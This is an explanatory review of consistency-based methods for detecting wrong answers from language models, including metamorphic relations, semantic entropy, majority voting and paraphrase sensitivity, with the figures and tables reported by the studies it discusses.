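*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaQA, a method that makes its follow-ups from the model's answer instead of the question. The model answers a question in a short sentence, then writes several sentences that mean the same and several that contradict it. It then judges separately whether each of these sentences is true. If the original answer is correct, the model should accept all the restatements and reject all the contradictions.

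Each rejected restatement scores 1, as does each accepted contradiction. A verdict of "not sure" scores 0.5 and every other verdict scores 0. The hallucination score is the average,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j}{N+M},$$

where $s_i$ and $a_j$ are the scores of the N restatements and M contradictions. MetaQA reports the answer as a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement, if S is at least 0.5.

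One model, for example, said that people use about 10% of their brains. It tended to repeat the myth when asked the question again, but rejected restatements of the claim when asked to judge them, and the score came to 0.75. One of the supposed contradictions in this test was "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the original claim. Rejecting this sentence means rejecting the myth, but the formula counts the rejection as support for the myth.

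Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions: 817 from TruthfulQA, 610 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and 155 from FreshQA, which tests current knowledge. They first had to update the reference answers to 238 of the TruthfulQA questions. The baseline was SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question repeatedly and checks whether the new answers support the first. In the averages below, precision is the share of reported answers that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the method reported, and F1 combines the two.

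| Model | Precision, MetaQA | Precision, SelfCheckGPT | F1, MetaQA | F1, SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.584 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.584 | 0.589 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 | 0.521 | 0.427 | 0.229 |

MetaQA has a higher F1 than SelfCheckGPT on every model, by 0.14 to 0.20. The abstract reports gains of 0.154 to 0.368, which these averages don't support. On GPT-4o, MetaQA caught half of the wrong answers and SelfCheckGPT caught 31%, but three in ten of MetaQA's reports were false alarms. MetaQA used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as answering the question alone. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

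### Generated code: strict and loose relations

Programs are easier to test in one respect, because the tester can run them and compare exact outputs. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024), the tester paraphrases a programming request, has the model write a program for each wording and looks for conflicting outputs. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, this method flagged 18 wrong programs and 12 correct ones, and missed another 6 wrong ones. A conflict shows that at least one program is wrong, but it may be one that the model wrote for a paraphrase rather than for the original request.

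Relations can also apply to the outputs of a single program. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested programs that language models write to solve planning problems, such as how many vans and trucks to hire at the lowest cost. Such a program may run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Li and Hai check for this by changing the figures and running the program again, so they don't need the correct plan for each problem, as a test suite would. For instance, raising the budget can't make the best plan worse, because every plan that was affordable before still is. Setting all requirements to zero must bring the cost to zero.

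Li and Hai proved that their relations hold for every program that uses the figures as the text describes, and their tests flagged 0.0% of the correct programs. They compared this with an earlier method that pushes one figure to an extreme and reports a missing constraint if the best result changes by less than 5%, which flagged 54.9% of the same programs. The earlier method flags correct programs when a limit has plenty of slack, because changing the limit then has little effect on the best result.

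Avoiding all false alarms meant that the tests detected only 56.1% of the main types of formulation error. For example, they can't detect a mistake in a constraint that never affects the result for the figures tested.

Fluri and colleagues accepted the same trade-off when they preferred strict relations, which have no exceptions, to loose ones, which usually hold. Strict relations miss errors because they are often so weak that wrong answers satisfy them. Under one LLMORPH relation, if a first sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model must not call the first and third contradictory. The violation rate in 3,013 tests was close to zero, although the model's source answer was wrong in 27% of them. Requiring the model to answer "entailment" would catch more mistakes but also cause false alarms, because everyday judgments about what one sentence implies are not always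 transitive.

Comparing outputs involves the same choice. Cho and colleagues set their similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the genuine violations in a trial set, giving up the rest to reduce false alarms.

Strict relations are better when nobody will review the violations, or when the tester wants to prove a minimum error rate. Loose relations can be worthwhile if a person reads each report. They can also help a team that reruns the same tests after every change to a model or prompt, as Terragni recommends. A steady rate of false alarms does less harm in that case because the team is looking for changes in the violation rate.

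### When a language model writes or judges the tests

In the LLMORPH study, Hermes 2 wrote the more complex follow-ups and was also one of the models under test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias. A model that misinterprets a word could write a paraphrase based on the wrong meaning and then give the same wrong answer to both versions. LLMORPH uses the model under test to write these follow-ups unless the user chooses another. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to write the tests, answer them and judge the results.

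They also warn that language models propose plausible-sounding but invalid relations. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of software that reads YAML, a common format for configuration files. A model had written a test on the assumption that spaces at the end of a file don't change its content. In YAML they sometimes do, so the test raised false alarms. When asked to repair the test, ChatGPT removed the false alarms that resembled the examples supplied, but others remained.

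Even a strict relation can lose its guarantee if the text is misread. Li and Hai's proofs assume that each figure in the text has been correctly identified as a cost, a capacity and so on, but in practice a language model identifies them. Among flagged programs whose final answer matched the label, Li and Hai traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. They attribute much of the rest to mistakes in reading the text.

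A language model that screens for false alarms also makes mistakes. Of the 54 violations that GPT-5.4 marked as suspicious in Zhou and colleagues' audit, people found at most five to be false alarms. Discarding all 54 would have removed about 49 genuine violations. To estimate how many false alarms GPT-5.4 missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the 306 violations it passed. If a sample of 100 contained no false alarms, the tester could be 95% confident that false alarms made up less than about 3% of the 306.

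## Asking the same question repeatedly, and errors that repeat

In the simplest consistency probe, the tester asks the model the same question several times in separate conversations and measures how much the answers differ. The tester doesn't write a follow-up input, so a bad transformation can't cause a false alarm, but the tester still has to decide when two answers mean the same thing. A larger drawback is that the probe can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

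A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

### Semantic entropy

Ten answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital, so counting distinct texts would exaggerate the disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

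1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 judged entailment, comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group k, then

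$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

This counting version needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model says seven times that a bridge opened in 1931, twice that it opened in 1932 and once that it opened in 1928. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

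where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The formula doesn't use the correct year, so the entropy is 0.80 whether the bridge opened in 1931, 1932 or 1940. As with paraphrases, the tester can conclude only that at least three of the ten answers are wrong.

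### How well repetition detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that a model gives by chance. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now several generations old.

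The method also raises false alarms. A model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The method put these answers in different groups because the full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date.

Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.76, depending on the model and the kind of task. On question answering it averaged 0.59 to 0.66 and did worse on all four models than perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a single answer are under the model. The study drew only five samples per question, which makes the entropy a coarser measure. But a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.63 to 0.74 on the same five samples, so the small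 sample can't fully explain semantic entropy's low scores.

Semantic entropy was often no better than chance at detecting hallucinations on GPT-5.4. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, report AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets. In their tests on four models, the sampled answers all fell into a single group, giving an entropy of 0, for between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset.

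Some of those single groups probably contained different answers. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of entailment, and two sentences that differ in one digit can score as very similar. For example, when GPT-5.4 read the amounts on handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50, but a version that kept the degrees of similarity and formed no groups scored 0.77. The answers must have varied in ways the grouping hid. Better comparison can detect such errors, but it can't help when the answers are identical.

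### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those identical wrong answers in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers entailed each other, and as inconsistent otherwise.

They counted both kinds of error in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, which covers science, and TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

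To measure how much harder these errors are to detect, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models. Both contained the same number of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other, alongside correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
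| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | no |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 | no |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | no |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 | yes |
| The same, with a second model's internal states | 0.94 | 0.87 | yes |

The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees the result for semantic entropy, because it selects errors on which the samples agree, and semantic entropy detects errors by disagreement among samples. The definition also explains how a detector can do worse than chance. If all self-consistent errors had an entropy of 0, they could tie with correct answers but never score higher. Ties count as half, so an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the correct answers also had an entropy of 0 and the other 8% had higher entropy than the errors. Across all four models and both datasets, semantic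 entropy's AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement between samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. A model tends to assign high probability to an answer it always gives, and to endorse that answer when asked to judge it.

Repeated errors are common in newer models too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that members of a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. On 77% of the GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples. That answer was wrong in 48% of these cases, although a few of the labels may be mistaken. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In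 a small check on 48 of the questions, Ding found the same pattern in Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent but less accurate than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness on easier questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, many of them from professional exams. They mostly varied the input, for example by rewording the question or reordering the options. About 6% of answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1 were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Keeping only the high-scoring answers would cut the error rate by about a third, but it would retain 60% of the 2,014 wrong answers because nine in ten answers scored that high.

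Farquhar and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning as causes of repeated wrong answers, while Tan and colleagues leave the causes open. One contributor may be the long reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Switching reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two models and five datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

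Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Like using a larger model in Tan and colleagues' study, switching on reasoning reduced errors overall but made the remaining errors more likely to repeat.

### A second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues address self-consistent errors by using a second model, which may not make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

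The second model doesn't answer the question. It processes the question together with the first model's answer, and the researchers record its internal states, the numbers it computes along the way. A small neural network turns these into a score for how likely the answer is to be wrong. Another network does the same with the first model's internal states, and the final score is a weighted average,

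$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}},$$

where λ is the weight of the second model. This takes one pass through the second model, while comparing sampled answers from both would take 10 to 20 extra generations. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

However, the classifier works without labels only after training. Both networks learn from answers marked right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues produced these marks by having Llama 3.1 70B compare each answer with a reference answer. They used more labelled examples to choose λ and which of the model's layers to take the internal states from.

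A tester who lacks labels for one subject could train the classifier on labels from another. When the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it still scored 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, though, so the result is little evidence of how well a classifier trained on trivia would work on legal advice or long proofs. Each test set also contained only one kind of error, whereas in practice a detector has to handle both.

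The results depend on which second model the tester uses. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's internal states alone gave an AUROC of 0.83, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best setting was λ = 1, which ignores the first model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model assess a weaker one, which isn't possible when testing the strongest model. But even the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC to 0.85.

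The 9.6% also comes from only one pair of models, and the larger one may have made fewer errors of any kind. Other pairs overlap more, including models from different companies. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, when independent errors would have produced about 45. In Ding's small check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

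### When more votes make the answer worse

The majority vote that supplies pseudo-labels in self-training can also be used to choose the answer a user sees, a technique called self-consistency. This often raises accuracy because wrong answers vary more than correct ones.

Voting over more samples lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. Accuracy on a single question therefore tends to either 1 or 0. Accuracy over a set of questions tends to the share on which the most probable answer is correct, and further sampling cannot raise it above that share.

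Llama 3.2 1B attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, a level already reached with about 64 attempts. The correct answer received more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems where it won, it needed fewer votes because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

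Voting can hurt most questions without lowering the average. Suppose a model's answers to each of four questions split 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% between the options. The correct option is the 50% one in the first question, the 30% one in the second, and a 10% one in the third and fourth:

| Question | One sample is correct | Vote of 64 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 97% |
| 2 | 30% | about 3% |
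| 3 | 10% | almost never |
| 4 | 10% | almost never |

The average is 25% either way, but voting has made three of the four questions worse.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found this pattern on GPQA Diamond with two small models, drawing 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, the vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

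Someone with the labels could avoid much of the damage by choosing the best number of votes for each question. That would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, although Bahuguna estimates that a few points of this come from choosing the number of votes and scoring the result on the same samples. Bahuguna also tested a rule that uses agreement instead of labels. The system drew eight samples and returned the most frequent answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it took the full vote of 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as taking the full vote on every question. The rule used about a third fewer samples but did not identify the questions on which voting did harm.

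The four hypothetical questions suggest why this is difficult. Their answers split in the same proportions, so they have the same agreement and semantic entropy (1.17 nats), and no measure of disagreement can separate the first question from the other three. This doesn't fully explain Bahuguna's data, where Llama's answers were correct on 28.6% of the questions with the highest agreement and 30.4% of those with the lowest, a result Bahuguna doesn't explain. Qwen is better evidence because Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When Qwen's agreement was highest, its answers were correct 52.5% of the time.

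Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not help either. Even when a sample from Qwen disagreed with the most frequent answer, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next option by hundreds of millions to one. Within a question, the model was no more confident in correct samples than in wrong ones. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five datasets, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

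Voting is still a reasonable default despite these results. In Althoubi's tests on mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. But this gain is an average, and without labels an operator can't tell which questions voting made worse.

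## Rewording and reformatting the question

A model may give the same wrong answer every time a question is worded one way, but a different answer when the wording changes. Testers therefore reword the question or reformat it, for example by numbering the answer options instead of lettering them. Both are invariance relations, so the correct answer must stay the same.

### Benchmark scores and single answers

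Many studies of sensitivity to wording run a benchmark (a standard set of labeled test questions) under several wordings and report how much the score changes. Others check whether the answer to each question changes. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 8 of ten right in the original wording, and questions 3 to 10 right after rewording. The score is 80% both times, although four answers changed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points overall, but also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

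A benchmark score requires labels and doesn't point to any particular answer. To catch individual errors, a tester has to compare answers question by question. The simplest score for a question is the share of wordings that produce the most common answer,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{c}{m},$$

where m is the number of wordings and c the number that give that answer. Take the question "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", an example from Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*. One of its paraphrases asks who succeeded Balfour. If a model names Henry Campbell-Bannerman under four of six wordings and H. H. Asquith under the other two, its agreement is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that named Asquith all six times would score 1, although Campbell-Bannerman is the right answer.

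*Just rephrase it!* (2024) used this share as a confidence score, with ten rephrasings per question. The models always gave their most probable answer, so only the wording could change the answer. At higher temperatures, some of the disagreement would have appeared even without rewording. To measure how much, the tester has to ask the question several times in its original wording.

Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for other tests. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

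### Does disagreement between wordings point to errors?

Cox and colleagues tested whether answers to several wordings of a question predict errors better than the same number of answers to one wording. They took 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and drew six answers per question from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, using either one wording or six paraphrases. They then used the variation among the six answers to predict whether the model was wrong.

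Spreading the answers across different wordings raised the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions. Six answers from six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers from one wording, which scored 0.835 and 0.692. Accuracy didn't drop. Raising the temperature also made the variation among answers more informative, but it lowered accuracy.

Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration. Calibration usually means, for example, that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, which AUROC doesn't measure.

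They also worked out how much of the variation comes from wording. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that places similar answers close together, and then split the variance:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid w)]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w])}_{\text{wording}}.$$

Here Y is the answer and w is the wording. The sampling part is the variance among answers to the same wording, averaged over wordings, and the wording part is the variance of the average answer across wordings.

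Suppose the tester draws three answers under each of two wordings and writes 1 for Campbell-Bannerman and 0 for Asquith. One wording gives 1, 1, 1 and the other gives 1, 0, 0. The total variance is 2/9. The variances within the two wordings are 0 and 2/9, which average 1/9. The wordings' averages are 1 and 1/3, and the variance between them is the remaining 1/9, so wording accounts for half the total. Some of that is chance, because two small samples will usually differ even if the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues put the chance level at one divided by the number of answers per wording, which is a third here.

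They applied this to two versions of Llama 2 7B: a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, trained further on human preferences. With three answers from each of four wordings, wording accounted for 44.2% of the base model's variance on TriviaQA and 46.3% of the chat model's, where chance would give 33.3%. The models differed more clearly in AUROC. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that the further training made the model more dependent on exact wording, but one pair of 2023 models is weak evidence for this.

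A later and broader comparison went the other way. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared agreement across paraphrases with agreement across repeated samples on six benchmarks, averaging over 16 models. They also tested their own method, C3. It leaves the question intact and puts an irrelevant sentence in front of it, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. It then measures how far the distribution of answers shifts. The AUROCs were:

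| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics questions | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repetition on all six. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the language model that writes the paraphrases, which can change a question's meaning. The results for C3 fit that explanation, since C3 adds an irrelevant sentence before the question and leaves the question's wording unchanged. But C3 also compares answers in a different way, so we can't tell from the table which difference helped.

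The studies used different models, questions and measures of disagreement, so neither result refutes the other. Paraphrasing may be more useful when the tester can collect only a few answers, as in Cox and colleagues' experiment, and when someone has checked the paraphrases. The gap between rewording and repetition is small compared with the gaps between benchmarks. On the statistics questions, every method was close to chance. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions on which the models gave the same wrong answers under every condition.

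Reordering the answer options may add more. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), the uncertainty in a single answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.682. Disagreement between answers after reordering the options improved on that by more than disagreement with a compressed copy of the model did. The study reports this for one very small model.

Some evidence for a link between sensitivity and error is weaker than it looks. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had a language model respond to 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and had another model score every response from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had much less spread between versions (R² = 0.70), which they call a scaling law. But part of that pattern is arithmetic, because one low score both lowers the average and increases the spread. If all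 11 versions score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one version drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Some of the versions also deliberately added ambiguity or unrelated background, so a worse response to them may not be an inconsistency.

### How large is the effect?

Early studies reported large swings in performance between prompts, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as capital letters and the spacing between parts of a prompt. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. In a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, Llama 2 70B's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

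Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to crude grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. The conventional way to grade multiple-choice questions is to take the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than the answer in its written reply. This can misidentify the model's answer if the model would have written something else first or named its choice in a different form.

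With this grader, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model read the replies and compared them with the labels, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, the conventional grader recognised equivalent expressions and was already as stable as the language model. The instability therefore came from rigid matching, which a carefully written program could also avoid.

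*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, the template typically influenced the scores for the next word more than the question did, which is a reason to distrust the raw probabilities.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and these results matter more for finding individual errors. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 14% of the questions, although the benchmark score hardly moved. The same happened for 48% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond and for 27% of the questions across all six benchmarks. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have little effect, which is fair for benchmark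 averages, but changing the template still exposed an error on about a quarter of the questions.

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), found losses in stronger models. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and asked the models to reply with the letter of an option. This table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind:

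| Model | Typos, split words and the like | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most of this is compatible with Hua and colleagues' results. Seven of the eight models in *Brittlebench* lost at most 1.2 points to paraphrases. The large losses seen in every model came from damaged words, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. The table also overstates the typical loss because it shows the worst change of each kind. Some of Llama's 21.6-point loss may be the sort of artefact Hua and colleagues describe, if stray quotation marks around a prompt led the model to reply in the wrong format.

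GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points on paraphrased questions is harder to dismiss. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more, but reasoning didn't help much in other tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its loss under three damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard typos in its thinking mode, more than in its standard mode.

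Much as Cox and colleagues split the variance in the answers themselves, Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were right, separating the effect of changes to the prompt from that of some questions being consistently harder than others. Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Each model answered each version once, so these shares include any random variation and are upper limits on the prompt's effect.

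For current models, score changes of dozens of points after rewording or reformatting are a reason to check the grader first. Typing errors lower scores by several points however the answers are graded, and individual answers change much more often than one would expect from the averages. Hua and colleagues didn't regrade the early studies, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap was real.

### Consistency as a way to rank models

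An operator could choose between models without labels, by counting changed answers, if more accurate models were always more consistent. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

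Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was +0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because the question's content has little effect on their output, but they add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of them are also the least accurate.

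Their accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation. Six of the roughly 25 small models have almost identical scores on every benchmark (22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%). Models as different as Falcon 7B and a BLOOM model with 0.56 billion parameters would match this closely if they always chose the same option number, but not if they guessed independently. Each score would then be the share of questions whose correct answer has that number. The instructions gave "1" as an example reply, and a weak model might have copied it. Such a model would be perfectly consistent under any rewording but no more accurate than chance, so six of them could account for much of the negative correlation.

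The operator therefore can't interpret a high consistency score without knowing roughly how capable the model is, which normally takes labels to find out. Shuffling the options would expose a model that always picks the same number, without needing labels, but Lunardi and colleagues kept the order fixed. Among the larger models, the correlation of +0.79 is based on only eight or nine models of very different quality, so it is weak support for using consistency to choose between two good ones. Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with its mini version suggested the opposite relationship.

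Paraphrasing seldom changes the accuracy ranking of models whose accuracies are far apart. Lunardi and colleagues tested models whose accuracy ranged from chance to 87%, and the order stayed nearly the same after rewording (a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark). But when Romanou and colleagues compared six open models much closer in accuracy, a single change to the prompts altered their order in 63% of cases.

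### When the paraphrase changes the question

A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning can cause a false alarm. If a paraphrase changes only the difficulty, the correct answer stays the same, so contradictory answers still prove an error. But the tester may mistake the effect of an easier question for sensitivity to wording.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a paraphrase that made a word problem easier. The original said that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. The paraphrase referred to "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction for the model. A program can easily compare the numbers in a paraphrase with those in the original, and in this study such a comparison found few changes of meaning.

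Duplicate paraphrases were a bigger problem. The researchers asked for two paraphrases of each question, but for 138 of 200 questions the generator returned the same one twice. At temperature 0, duplicates inflate the agreement score without testing anything.

Language models may also make questions easier in general when they paraphrase them. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be why paraphrases did so little harm in their tests. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have replaced unusual phrasing with the standard language that models handle best. If so, the small losses are weak evidence of how the models would handle questions reworded by people.

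Rewording the answer options also changes the difficulty. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compared the probability a model assigned to each option's original wording with the probability it assigned to the option's best paraphrase. Right and wrong options became more probable by similar amounts, but small differences between them affected the score. When a 1-billion-parameter model answered easy science questions in English, the wrong options gained slightly more and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On harder questions in Spanish, the right options gained slightly more and accuracy rose by 4.0 points.

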